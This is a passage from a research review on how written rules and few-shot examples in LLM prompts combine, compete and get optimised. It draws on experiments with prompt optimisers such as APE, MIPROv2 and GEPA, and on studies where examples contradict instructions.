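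The way the losses combine supports the same conclusion. Among the 15 smaller models, a single constraint lowered scores by 15 to 23 points, depending on its type. These losses sum to 94 points, but all five constraints together lowered scores by only 27. In mathematics, five constraints did barely more harm than one about length. If each constraint strained the model separately, the combined loss should have been much larger. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) makes the same comparison in a full factorial experiment that crosses three levels each of format, persona and urgency. With three factors, the gap between the actual score and the sum of the separate effects also includes the interactions between each pair, so it doesn't isolate an effect that requires all three.

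A useful rule can still be worth including. But adding a rule the model would follow anyway lowers performance, though probably by a few points or less on mathematics for a strong model.

### What the examples supplied

To test whether examples teach a model which outputs go with which inputs, Min, Lyu and colleagues (*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, 2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones. They used six models, including GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples in the prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct labels, and the models still scored much higher than they did without examples.

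Other changes lowered scores more. Most scores fell by 3 to 16 points when the researchers kept the labels but replaced the inputs with sentences from unrelated text. Scores fell by 5 to 16 points when they replaced the labels with random English words in the usual set-up, where the model predicts a label from an input. So the examples mainly supplied the list of possible labels, the kind of text to expect, and the format. The evidence theory predicts this for a familiar task such as judging whether a review is positive, because a few reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are enough to identify the task, even when some of the labels are wrong.

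The result has limits. Labels that were always wrong lowered GPT-J's classification performance by nearly 10 points. Shivagunde and colleagues repeated the test on ten models, using four examples. Nine models lost 0 to 6 points, but Llama-2-70B, one of the two largest, lost 18.6. Llama-2-70B also lost about 14 points when the example inputs were unrelated to the task, while GPT2-xl, the smallest model, lost nothing. The more capable model relied more on the content of the examples.

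*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues, 2026) separates form from content in newer models. Nine models played the controller in a recorded flight around San Francisco Bay, answering the pilot's 36 radio calls in order. The five system prompts ranged from one that only assigned the role to one with a long list of restrictions. The researchers ran each prompt with and without the full transcript of a different flight as a worked example.

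The transcript made the replies of eight of the nine models more similar to the real controller's. On average, ROUGE-L rose by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, from a base of about 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.035 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.009 when each continued from its own earlier replies. But GPT-5.5, as judge, rated the replies only 0.036 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Its ratings averaged about 4.1 for the handling of aircraft call signs and 2.1 for giving the right instruction. A human expert, who could see the judge's ratings, scored 180 of the replies about a point higher but also gave correctness the lowest score.

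This makes sense because the transcript shows how controllers talk, but not which frequency or runway another flight needs. The similarity scores alone would have been misleading about what the example achieved.

The transcript also helped less as the prompts gained rules. When the models continued from their own replies, it raised ROUGE-L by 0.028 under the lightest prompt and by 0.007 under a strict set of rules, but lowered it by 0.008 under the heaviest prompt. This pattern suggests that rules can substitute for examples, but the heaviest prompt already contained sample exchanges, so the experiment was partly adding examples to examples. All five prompts also shared a block of rules about radio phrasing, so none tested the transcript without rules.

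Under the heaviest prompt, models also often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed a real instruction. Each empty reply stayed in the conversation and made the next one more likely. When the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's, the score with this prompt and the transcript rose from 0.159 to 0.224. Most of the damage came from this build-up of errors rather than an inability to answer individual calls.

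### What the rules supplied

Definitions, like examples, supplied information about labels. Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023), in *Did You Read the Instructions?*, sorted the sentences of the definitions in *Super-NaturalInstructions* by what they described: the input, the action, the output, or the labels and their meanings. They always kept two examples in the prompt and retrained the models with one kind of sentence missing. These are the ROUGE-L scores for the 3-billion-parameter T5:

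| Definition | All tasks | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| Without secondary details | 52.2 | 66.7 |
| Without the description of the input | 51.6 | 64.9 |
| Without label information | 43.9 | 55.3 |
| No definition | 44.3 | 55.6 |

Removing the label information hurt performance as much as removing the whole definition. A short form that listed only the task's category, domain, type of reasoning and labels scored 53.2 overall and 73.4 on classification, about the same as the full definition. Randomly shuffling the definition's words still kept almost half of its benefit, with a score of 48.6.

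Label information has two parts, the names of the labels and what they mean. Removing the list of names did not lower performance if the same set of labels had appeared in training, but lowered it by 15.9 points if it had not. Removing the meanings lowered performance by 13.2 points on label sets seen in training and by 6.1 on unseen ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that definitions help a model work out what a common label such as "yes" means in a given task. Examples already show some of the names, which helps explain why definitions and examples overlapped so much, though two examples show much less about how to tell the labels apart.

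Because of the retraining, these figures show only what a model can learn to do without. A finished model that relies on full definitions might be hurt more by losing the other parts. Separating the effects of label names and meanings in a finished model requires varying them independently. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) is designed to do this for text labeling, presenting the same eight examples with no list of labels, with a list of names, and with full definitions.

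Sometimes instructions improved a model's score even when random words replaced them. Shivagunde and colleagues took prompts with four examples and added a description of the task at the top and a short question after every input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?". These additions raised GPT2-xl's score from 28.1 to 40.7, and random words of the same length raised it to 40.4. The larger Llama-2-70B improved only with the real instructions, which raised its score from 49.1 to 64.5, while the random words lowered it slightly to 48.2.

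The researchers attribute the strange result in the smaller models to repetition. Another of their comparisons suggests that it also matters whether the examples and the test input have the same layout. When the question followed the test input but not the examples, GPT2-xl scored 13.3, far below the 30.4 it scored when the question appeared nowhere in the prompt. Eight of the other nine models also scored lower with the question placed this way. The exception was the instruction-tuned version of OPT-30B, which scored 59.0 with the question and 55.1 without it. For untuned models, the question therefore seems to have worked partly as a marker for where the answer goes, which helps only if the examples include it too.

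Gemini 2.5 Pro was well past that stage, and Bohr's secondary measures show that its rule reduced docstrings while its examples did not. Neither example function had a docstring, but with the examples alone the model wrote docstrings for 99.5% of its functions and classes, the same as with an empty system prompt. The rule, which explicitly discouraged docstrings, cut the figure to 38%. The examples were small separate functions, and the model did imitate that, with the number of functions in each program rising from 3.2 to 4.4. The rule alone lowered the number to 2.0, and adding the examples to it raised the number only to 2.2. Any short example leaves out most things, so what two examples omit is weak evidence of what their author doesn't want, whereas a rule can prohibit it directly.

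## Evidence from automatic prompt search

The crossed experiments depended on the rules and examples the researchers wrote, and a clumsy rule beside well-chosen examples makes rules in general look weak. Prompt optimisers reduce this problem. These programs try many versions of a prompt, score each one on questions with known answers, and keep the best. If rules and examples get the same number of trials, the result depends less on how well one person writes.

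### How the search works

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a program called Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) to search for rules. APE generates candidate rules by showing a language model a few inputs with their outputs and asking what instruction could have produced them. It then places each rule before training questions, measures how often the target model answers correctly, and discards the low-scoring rules. It can then have the model paraphrase the best rules and repeat the process. The chosen rules did at least as well as rules written by people on all 24 short language tasks they tested.

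Later programs produce new rules in other ways. ProTeGi gives a model the questions that the target model got wrong, asks it to critique the current rule, and has it rewrite the rule to address the critique.

Searching over examples is simpler because the program doesn't have to write anything. It runs the target model on labeled questions and keeps the ones the model gets right, along with everything the model wrote before its answer, so an example contains a rationale whenever the model reasoned. The program then draws a few examples at random, scores the set, and repeats. It can also take the best set so far and swap one example for another, a method called mutation. If the model gets 30 of 50 questions right, there are 4,060 possible sets of three, so 32 trials cover less than 1% of them.

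Automatic prompt search is a fairer test than a comparison of hand-written prompts, but it has limits. A search for rules depends on the model that writes them, and a search for examples can only choose from its pool. When a search picks the best of 32 candidates based on 50 questions, the winner's score is also partly luck, so researchers have to test it on questions that the search never used.

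### Searching over rules, examples, and both

Wan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Better or Show Smarter?*, optimised rules and examples separately and together. Their main tests used 26 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that was difficult for models of the time, with 20% of the questions for the search and 80% for the final test. They also used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Each search had 32 trials, and each set contained three examples. These are the accuracies with ProTeGi as the rule optimiser, along with the interaction (the combined gain minus the two separate gains):

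| Target model and test | Neither optimised | Rule | Examples | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, BIG-Bench Hard | 60.30 | 68.13 | 72.92 | 77.29 | −3.5 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.14 | 65.91 | 75.77 | 79.01 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, BIG-Bench Hard | 75.07 | 80.39 | 82.42 | 84.49 | −3.3 |
| GPT-3.5, 11 of the tasks | 58.99 | 68.90 | 76.79 | 80.17 | −6.5 |
| PaLM 2, MMLU | 65.77 | 69.73 | 72.75 | 72.31 | −4.4 |

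(The first three rows used mutation to find the examples, and the last two used random search.)

The prompt in the first column already contains "Let's think step by step" and a sentence about the answer format, so the table shows what optimising each part adds to a generic rule.

Optimising the rule raised PaLM 2's score by 7.8 points, and optimising the examples raised it by 12.6. Optimising both raised it by 17.0, which is 3.5 less than the sum of the separate gains. The gains were roughly additive for Gemini 1.0 Pro, but the combined gain was less than the sum for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5. On MMLU, optimising the rule raised the score by 4.0 points on its own but lowered it by 0.4 when the examples were already optimised.

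Wan and colleagues nevertheless describe optimising both the rule and the examples as "greater than the sum of its parts". As evidence, they compare three ways of using 32 trials on PaLM 2. Using all 32 on the rule and adding three random examples gave 70.81%, using all 32 on the examples gave 72.92%, and using 8 on the rule and 24 on the examples gave 76.41%. This is a good reason to divide the trials, but the result doesn't require a positive interaction between the rule and the examples. If the first few trials of any search bring the largest gains, dividing the trials helps even when the gains partly overlap.

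Much of the 3.5-point shortfall arises because scores cannot exceed 100%. On four of the 26 tasks, adding the two gains to the starting score predicts more than that. For example, on a puzzle about who is lying, PaLM 2 scored 55.5% at the start, 82% with the rule and 93.5% with the examples, which predicts 120%. The combined prompt scored 99.5%. Capping those four predictions at 100% reduces the average shortfall to 1.1 points. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same correction only reduces it from 3.3 points to 2.4.

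The interaction also varies so much between tasks that PaLM 2's average, with a standard error of about 2.5 points, is not clearly different from zero. The interaction was negative on 18 tasks and positive on 8, ranging from −33.5 points on adjective order to +26 on multi-step arithmetic. The arithmetic result depended on the optimiser. Accuracy was 38% with the starting prompt, 43% with the ProTeGi rule, 51.5% with the examples and 82.5% with both. The APE rule scored 62.5% by itself and 75% with the examples, one point below what the separate gains would add up to.

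Wan and colleagues use the APE prompts to illustrate how rules and examples can reinforce each other. With the rule alone, the model wrote out its steps in words but made arithmetic errors. With the examples alone, it wrote only calculations. With both, it explained its steps and made fewer errors. Their explanation is plausible, but the effects here were additive, which can also happen when the rule and the examples fix different faults.

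The search picked new examples after it had settled on a rule, so those examples suited the rule and favored the combined prompt. If the researchers had reused the examples they found for the generic rule, the overlap might have been larger.

### What the winning examples did

Choosing good examples helped more than optimising the rule. PaLM 2 scored 72.92% with the generic rule and optimised examples, compared with 70.81% with the ProTeGi rule and three random examples. With half the search budget, the optimised examples still scored higher, at 71.48%. Which examples were used also mattered more than how many. Three optimised examples beat 20 random ones, which scored 66.91%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better with three selected examples than with every question it had answered correctly in the search set.

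One task asked the model to follow seven people as they repeatedly swapped partners or objects. With little more than a request to work step by step, PaLM 2 scored 38%. The best rule told it to track several pieces of information and watch each swap, which raised the score to 52%. With the best examples, it scored 86%. These listed what both people had before and after each swap, and the model copied this layout. A rule could have specified the same layout, but the search didn't find one that did. On a sarcasm task where step-by-step reasoning does not help, the best examples gave the answer directly, and the model did the same, even though the rule told it to work in stages.

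Example search therefore also selects rationales. It can find a useful layout for them or drop them when they don't help, so the researcher doesn't have to know which is better.

Optimised examples also generalised better to new questions. On MMLU, which has much smaller search sets, optimising the rule raised accuracy on the search questions at least as much as optimising the examples did, but the gain did not carry over to the test questions. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, the optimised rule lowered test accuracy from 69.06% to 68.63%.

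### Examples hidden inside rules

A rule optimiser has access to labeled questions and sometimes copies them into the rule. Wan and colleagues found this in many of the best-scoring rules. ProTeGi's rule for the order of adjectives began with a general ordering (opinion, then size, and so on) and continued with four worked cases, each with the model's earlier mistake and a correction. The full rule scored 84.5%, the worked cases alone scored 80.5%, and the rule without them scored 71.0%.

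These three scores and the generic prompt's 55.5% make a rough two-by-two comparison inside a single "rule". The general part alone added 15.5 points and the worked cases alone added 25. Together they added 29, so the interaction was −11.5 points. Adding three optimised examples to the complete text left the score at 84.5%, probably because the rule already contained some examples.

Examples hidden in the rules make the earlier table harder to interpret. Where the "rule" column includes worked examples, part of the measured overlap is between two sets of examples rather than between examples and a rule.

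A rule can also overfit to the conditions of its search. Zhou and colleagues selected their rules in prompts without examples. Adding examples afterward lowered accuracy on three of the 24 tasks: finding a rhyme, naming the larger of two animals, and giving a word's second letter. They suggest that the selected rules had overfitted to prompts without examples. When they selected rules by their scores with examples present, the results were comparable or slightly better on every task except rhymes. Wan and colleagues' main findings held when they searched for examples before rules or alternated between the two.

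### Rules that beat a joint search

The next widely used optimiser, MIPROv2, searches over rules and examples together. As *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) describes it, the program first collects several sets of examples from the model's own successful answers. It then has a model propose rules based on those examples and a description of the task. Finally, it searches for the best pairing of a rule with a set of examples. Testing every pairing would take a lot of computation, so it uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the scores of the pairings tried so far and uses it to choose which to try next.

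*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) got better results by optimising rules alone. In each round, GEPA runs a prompt on a few training questions and collects the model's outputs, its reasoning and any written feedback from the scoring program, such as an error message. A language model reads this and revises the rule. If the new rule does better on the same questions, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.

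GEPA keeps any rule that does best on at least one question, unless another rule in the pool makes it redundant. When choosing which of these to revise, it more often picks rules that lead on many questions, rather than always taking the top scorer. A rule that solves an unusual case can therefore contribute even if its average score is poor.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 Mini on six tasks. One of them, HotpotQA, requires combining facts from several documents, and its results differ so much from the rest that it helps to separate them:

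| Search | HotpotQA | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2, rules only | 38.0 | 61.0 | 57.1 |
| MIPROv2, rules and examples | 58.0 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| GEPA, rules only | 69.0 | 64.5 | 65.2 |

Including examples in MIPROv2's search raised the overall average by 1.5 points, but only because of HotpotQA. On the other five tasks it lowered the average by 2.2 points, with the largest loss, 8.5 points, on a task about protecting private information. A joint search has many more combinations to try, so it can miss a good rule that a narrower search would find. The experiment had no condition with optimised examples alone, so it can't show whether the combined effect of rules and examples is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

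Agrawal and colleagues attribute GEPA's advantage to newer models, which are better at following instructions and reflecting on their own errors, and to a design that uses both abilities. They also found that GEPA's rules carried over to new questions better than optimised examples did, whereas Wan and colleagues had found the reverse. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's.

GEPA's rules are often detailed general instructions, which the researchers contrast with the hidden examples in earlier work. But its HotpotQA rule also contains illustrations. In one, a summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model is told to search for the region and given a sample query. Nobody has reported removing these illustrations to measure their effect.

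### Comparisons from 2026

Later comparisons have not produced a consistent winner. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) compared several optimisers, running each ten times on nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with GPT-4o as the target model and GPT-5 writing the rules. MIPROv2, which could use examples, averaged 87.3%, and GEPA averaged 87.0%. A hand-written prompt with three worked examples scored 82.9%, and one without examples scored 71.3%. Three unoptimised examples with rationales therefore produced about three-quarters of either optimiser's gain over the prompt without examples.

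On one of these tasks, deciding whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the hand-written examples beat every optimiser in the main comparison, scoring 85.6% against 77.6% for MIPROv2 and 69.8% for GEPA. With 50 training questions, Singhal and colleagues got their best results on this task by starting their own rule optimiser from prompts that contained examples. The final prompts often no longer contained any examples, which suggests that the optimiser had turned what the examples conveyed into rules.

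Yi, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction*, compared six methods on posts from Reddit, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model. One task was to decide whether the writer expressed stress, and the other was to choose all the emotions that applied from 28 labels. The winner depended on the task, the model and the measure. (Macro-F1 gives every label equal weight, however rare it is. GEPA+merge is a version of GEPA that also combines parts of two prompts.)

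| Task and model | Best macro-F1 | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stress, 8B | GEPA, 67.8 | GEPA, 63.5 |
| Stress, 32B | GEPA+merge, 71.8 | Unoptimised examples, 68.5 |
| Emotions, 8B | MIPROv2, 16.8 | MIPROv2, 23.7 |
| Emotions, 32B | GEPA+merge, 25.1 | GEPA, 26.0 |

Some of the rewritten rules were wrong about the task. One limited the answer to a single main emotion, although the task allowed several. Another listed numeric codes for the 28 labels, only three of them correct, and the score on the development questions fell from 31.6 to 17.8. An example search is less prone to such errors because it takes its answers from labeled data. Choosing prompts by development score was also unreliable here, since three selected stress prompts ranked in the opposite order on the test.

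Rule search alone also brings modest gains on classification. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* tested whether models could tell if a table supports or refutes a claim, with no examples in any prompt. With Qwen3-8B, MIPROv2's rules lowered average accuracy over four datasets by 0.7 points under direct answering and raised it by 1.8 points under chain of thought. Switching from direct answering to chain of thought, without any optimisation, raised accuracy by about 15 points.

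Even a real gain may come from a shift in how readily the model chooses each label. Another optimiser in that study, SIMBA, raised Qwen3-32B's direct-answering accuracy on the TabFact dataset from 64.1% to 67.6%. It added a rule to answer "refutes" when the table contradicted the order stated in a claim, and to avoid answering "not enough info". The model then got 1,232 more of the refuted claims right and 929 fewer of the supported ones, so the rule mainly made it more likely to reject claims. A few labeled examples might have corrected the same bias, which would make the rule and the examples substitutes.

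### Better models or better search

The results in *GEPA* are strong evidence that the search method itself matters. When both methods optimised only rules for GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA beat MIPROv2 by 8.1 points, more than five times what MIPROv2 gained by including examples. Agrawal and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B on four tasks, changing only how GEPA picks which rule to revise. Always revising the top scorer gave an average of 54.9%, while GEPA's own method gave 61.3%. MIPROv2's joint search of rules and examples averaged 55.1% on the same tasks. With the cruder selection, rule search would therefore have roughly tied with joint search, and there would have been no reversal to report.

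The results of prompt search also depend on the starting prompt. In a test in *ESPO* (2026), every method started from the same deliberately weak rule, which averaged 31.1%. Adding examples from the model's own successful answers gave 29.7%, MIPROv2 reached 44.0%, and COPRO, an optimiser that rewrites only the rule, reached 50.9%. GEPA and ESPO, the paper's new method, both diagnose errors before rewriting, and they scored 20 to 30 points higher than MIPROv2 and COPRO. Good examples are hard to collect while a bad rule is producing the answers. Wan and colleagues' example search had a better chance because it started from a harmless rule.

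Better models probably contribute as well, whether the better model is the one that follows the rules (the target) or the one that writes them. In a test of instruction following, Singhal and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the target but changed the writer from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Performance improved by 11.5%, so a better writer helps even when the target stays the same. However, a strong writer is not essential. Rules that GEPA developed entirely with the small Qwen3 8B model scored 62.0% on GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with 58.7% for the prompts MIPROv2 developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

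None of these comparisons runs GEPA on a model as old as PaLM 2, so they don't show whether a good rule search could have beaten examples on older models too. They also don't include a search for examples as elaborate as GEPA's search for rules. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their example searches were basic, but these still outperformed the rule searches of the time. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) compares a newer example-only optimiser with MIPROv2. Its three runs of MIPROv2 on one small classification task scored 84, 78 and 76, which shows how noisy such comparisons can be. GEPA's results show that a well-designed search over rules can beat a weaker search over rules and examples together. Whether equally good examples would add anything to GEPA's rules remains untested.

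## Experiments in which the examples contradict the rule

When a rule and its examples agree, a correct answer doesn't show which of them the model used. With the shop's combined prompt, a model would label the broken kettle message "complaint" whether it ignored the rule or the examples. If the examples labeled such messages "question" instead, the model's next label would show which one it had followed. Such conflicts also arise by accident. PaLM 2, for example, copied the direct answers in its optimized examples, although its rule was to reason in stages.

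### How many examples outweigh a rule

In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) wrote conversations that begin with a rule, such as answering "USA" to every question. The next 1 to 50 replies are prewritten and all break the rule in the same way, for instance by answering "EU". The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply.

The experiment covered 13 models and 12 conversation lengths, with 35 sets of questions for each rule and length. Five rules called for a fixed phrase, and eight called for a full answer, such as a translation into Russian after examples in French. In the table, "followed" is the share of answers that followed the rule, averaged over all lengths. "Switch" is the smallest number of contrary examples at which no more than half of the answers followed the rule.

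| Model | Fixed phrase: followed | Fixed phrase: switch | Full answer: followed | Full answer: switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none by 50 | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |

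Some models switched from following the rule to following the examples after a single contrary example, while Llama 3.3 still gave the required phrase 95% of the time after 50 such examples. Llama did switch in tests with full answers. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for why Llama was steadier than the other models.

General ability did little to predict whether models followed the rule. On fixed phrases, rule-following did not correlate significantly with scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, or IFBench, a test of instruction following. On full answers, the correlations were 0.35 for GPQA and 0.55 for IFBench. With 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

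Training has a clearer effect. In one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training on preferences between answers raised rule-following on full answers from 4% to 22%. A further stage of reinforcement learning did not raise it further.

Most models followed the rule for longer with full answers, which the researchers attribute to the variety of the replies. They tested this explanation on three models with two more kinds of rule. One asked for a single word that depended on the question ("science" or "humanities"), and the other asked for short passages about animals or geography regardless of the question. GPT-5.2 followed the single-word rule 17% of the time and the passage rules 79 to 94%, and Gemma-3 27B showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, with 93% on single words and 51 to 73% on passages. Identical replies therefore seem to make some models, but not all,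 less likely to follow a rule.

Reasoning before answering helped both models the researchers tried it on. On full answers, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. In one of the remaining failures, Hermes-4 wrote in its reasoning that the rule required Russian but the replies were in French, and that the user had probably made a mistake. It then answered in French. This is close to the Bayesian reading of a prompt. In another failure, its reasoning concluded that it should answer "USA", but it then wrote "EU".

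The examples in this experiment look like the model's own earlier replies, so they may affect it differently from samples that a user supplies. When the first message explained that the replies had been fixed in advance, five of six models followed the rule more often, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute that drop to noise, but 48 points is too large for noise, even with the 15 trials they ran at each length.

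### One sentence that reverses a rule

*Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) uses a single sentence as the contrary evidence, and nothing in the prompt marks it as an example. The rule tells the model to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". The model then continues an unfinished sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray", and the researchers record the probability of each word. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with 30 words, which make 870 ordered pairs.

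Without the rule, the ordinary word ("mouse") had an average probability of 18%, and the other word ("letter") had 0%. With the rule, "letter" rose to 59% and "mouse" fell to 2%, so the model was applying the redefinition.

Next, the researchers inserted an example sentence between the rule and the unfinished sentence. The example either used a word normally ("The mouse eats crumbs") or replaced it with the other word ("The letter eats crumbs"). Without a rule, the example with the replaced word raised "mouse" by about 5 points and barely changed "letter", so the model did not learn the new meaning from usage alone. With a rule, the effect depended on how the rule and the example were related.

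The table shows percentage-point changes in a follow-up on 56 pairs, in which the rule applied "for the rest of this conversation". When the rule redefines "mouse", the unfinished sentence is about mailing a letter.

| Relation | Rule | Inserted sentence | Word the rule calls for | Ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | "letter", +15 | "mouse", 0 |
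| Contradicting | "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | "mouse", −36 | "letter", +50 |
| Competing | "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | "letter", −28 | "mouse", +34 |
| Compatible | "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse", +5 | "letter", +2 |

A reinforcing sentence uses "letter" for a mouse, as the rule does, and in the main experiment it changed almost nothing. A contradicting sentence makes the opposite substitution to the rule's. A competing sentence makes no substitution and still calls a mouse a "mouse" after the rule has replaced that word with "letter". Contradicting and competing sentences both reversed the model's preference.

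A compatible sentence uses the redefined word in its old sense and doesn't indicate what to call a letter. In the main experiment, such a sentence weakened the rule's effect but didn't reverse it. This result is shaky because, across four rewordings of the rule, the change in the probability of the required word ranged from −8 to +5 points.

In the contradicting case, the sentence raised "letter" by 50 points with the rule and by 10 without it, an interaction of +40. The interaction for "mouse", −36, is less informative because "mouse" started near 0% without the rule and could not fall. The interaction for "letter" also appears when measured in odds. Given the main experiment's starting values of 18% without the rule and 2% with it, the sentence multiplied the odds of "letter" by about 1.8 and about 50, respectively. If the rule and the sentence acted as independent evidence, the two factors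 would be equal. The direction of the rule also matters, because the same sentence left one redefinition intact and reversed the other.

Goworek and Dubossarsky suggest that the model's output tracks the logical relation between rule and usage, but a simpler account fits the same four results. In every row, the model ends up preferring the word in the inserted sentence. A rule may make both words plausible, and the model then favors whichever came last. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate this kind of priming from a real change of interpretation.

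The evidence also comes from one mid-sized 2024 model that answered without reasoning. Reasoning made a big difference in Camassa and Shiller's conversations, so newer models that reason first may well stick to a redefinition more reliably.

### Habit as a third influence

A model also has habits from its training, such as calling a good review "positive", and these can support either the rule or the examples. When the rule told Claude Opus 4.6 to reply "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" and the examples showed the opposite, it followed the rule 87% of the time. When the rule and the examples were swapped, it followed the rule 6% of the time. The gap between these two rates averaged only 12 points across all 13 models. On full answers, the gap averaged 4 points and ranged from +48 for GPT-5.2 to −51 for Kimi K2.

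The best-known early experiments gave models no written rule and tested whether examples could override what the models had learned in training. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that good reviews became "negative" and bad ones "positive". They gave 16 examples of each label and scored answers against the true labels, so a score below 50% meant that the model was following the examples. One large OpenAI model fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models' scores barely changed. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned versions never fell below 50%. Larger models were therefore more likely to follow examples that contradicted their training, and instruction tuning reduced this effect.

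Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute the claim that small models ignore reversed labels. Models could partly learn the reversal, but they stayed less certain of reversed labels than of normal ones even when examples filled the whole prompt. The paper also tested adding rules that stated the reversal, such as "negative means positive and positive means negative". The best of these rules helped when there were few examples and made no difference when there were many, so a rule and examples can also substitute for each other when the task goes against the model's habits.

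In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested newer small models by placing examples with reversed labels under an ordinary instruction to classify reviews. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% with the instruction alone and 47.4% with eight reversed examples. Krishna Kumar concludes that models of up to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. But that rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which no answer can do. At 47.4% accuracy, the model's answers were split about evenly between following the instruction and following the examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues used four times as many examples on two-label tasks, and a longer prompt might have led this model to follow the reversed labels more often too.

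The mix of labels can matter as much as their number. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave untuned models eight labeled examples, then asked whether a description fitted a cat or a dog. Qwen3-8B recognized 42% of the dogs when seven examples were labeled "cat" and one "dog", but none when all eight were labeled "cat".

A rule can oppose habit without any examples in the prompt. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to choose a wrong option, give the opposite sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. Taking only questions that a model got right under normal instructions, they counted how often it gave the usual answer anyway. These are the results for one dataset of each kind:

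| Model size (parameters) | Reading questions | Sentiment | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 96% | 96% | 61% |
| 2 billion | 98% | 90% | 22% |
| 4 billion | 81% | 29% | 20% |
| 9 billion | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 27 billion | 4% | 3% | 18% |

The smallest models almost always gave the usual answer on the first two tasks, and the largest rarely did. The arithmetic column is less reliable because any wrong number counts as a departure from the usual answer, and the 2-billion-parameter model could solve only about 11 of the 180 sums in the first place. On the reading questions, random guessing among the four options would score 25%, so the 9-billion-parameter model's score is not good evidence that it understood the rule.

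The wording of the rule mattered most for models of intermediate size. On a set of financial sentences, the 9-billion-parameter model's rate averaged 57% across three phrasings of the rule, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points.

Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that doing a task and following an instruction are separate abilities. But with reasoning turned off, their test requires a model to find the right answer and then change it before writing anything. Some small models may have failed because they could not combine these steps, even if they could do each separately.

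These results and those of Jerry Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models are more likely to follow the prompt over habits from training, whether the prompt gives a rule or examples. That would explain why general ability poorly predicts Camassa and Shiller's results, where the rule and the examples that contradict it are both in the prompt.

### Order and distance

Later examples tend to influence a model's answers more than earlier ones. Kossen and colleagues switched from normal to reversed labels, or from reversed to normal, halfway through a prompt. After equal numbers of each, the models' answers tended to follow whichever kind came second.

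Models respond differently when two rules conflict than when examples contradict a rule. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open models. The models followed the first rule 72 to 95% of the time when both rules were in one message, but only 23 to 63% of the time when the rules were in separate messages. They almost never mentioned the conflict.

In both the USA–EU conversations and the word redefinitions, the rule comes before the contrary evidence. Every example Camassa and Shiller added also moved the rule further from the final question, so their switch points confound the number of examples with the distance. Repeating the rule just before that question would help separate the two effects.

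They came close to doing this in a side experiment on fixed phrases. Just before the final question, they asked each model to predict whether it would follow the rule or the pattern. With this request, the share of answers that followed the rule rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 33% for Kimi K2, but fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 89% to 66% for Llama 3.1 70B. The request described the competing pattern as well as the rule, and most models predicted that they would follow the pattern, so writing the prediction may itself have pushed some of them toward it.

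## Measurements inside the model

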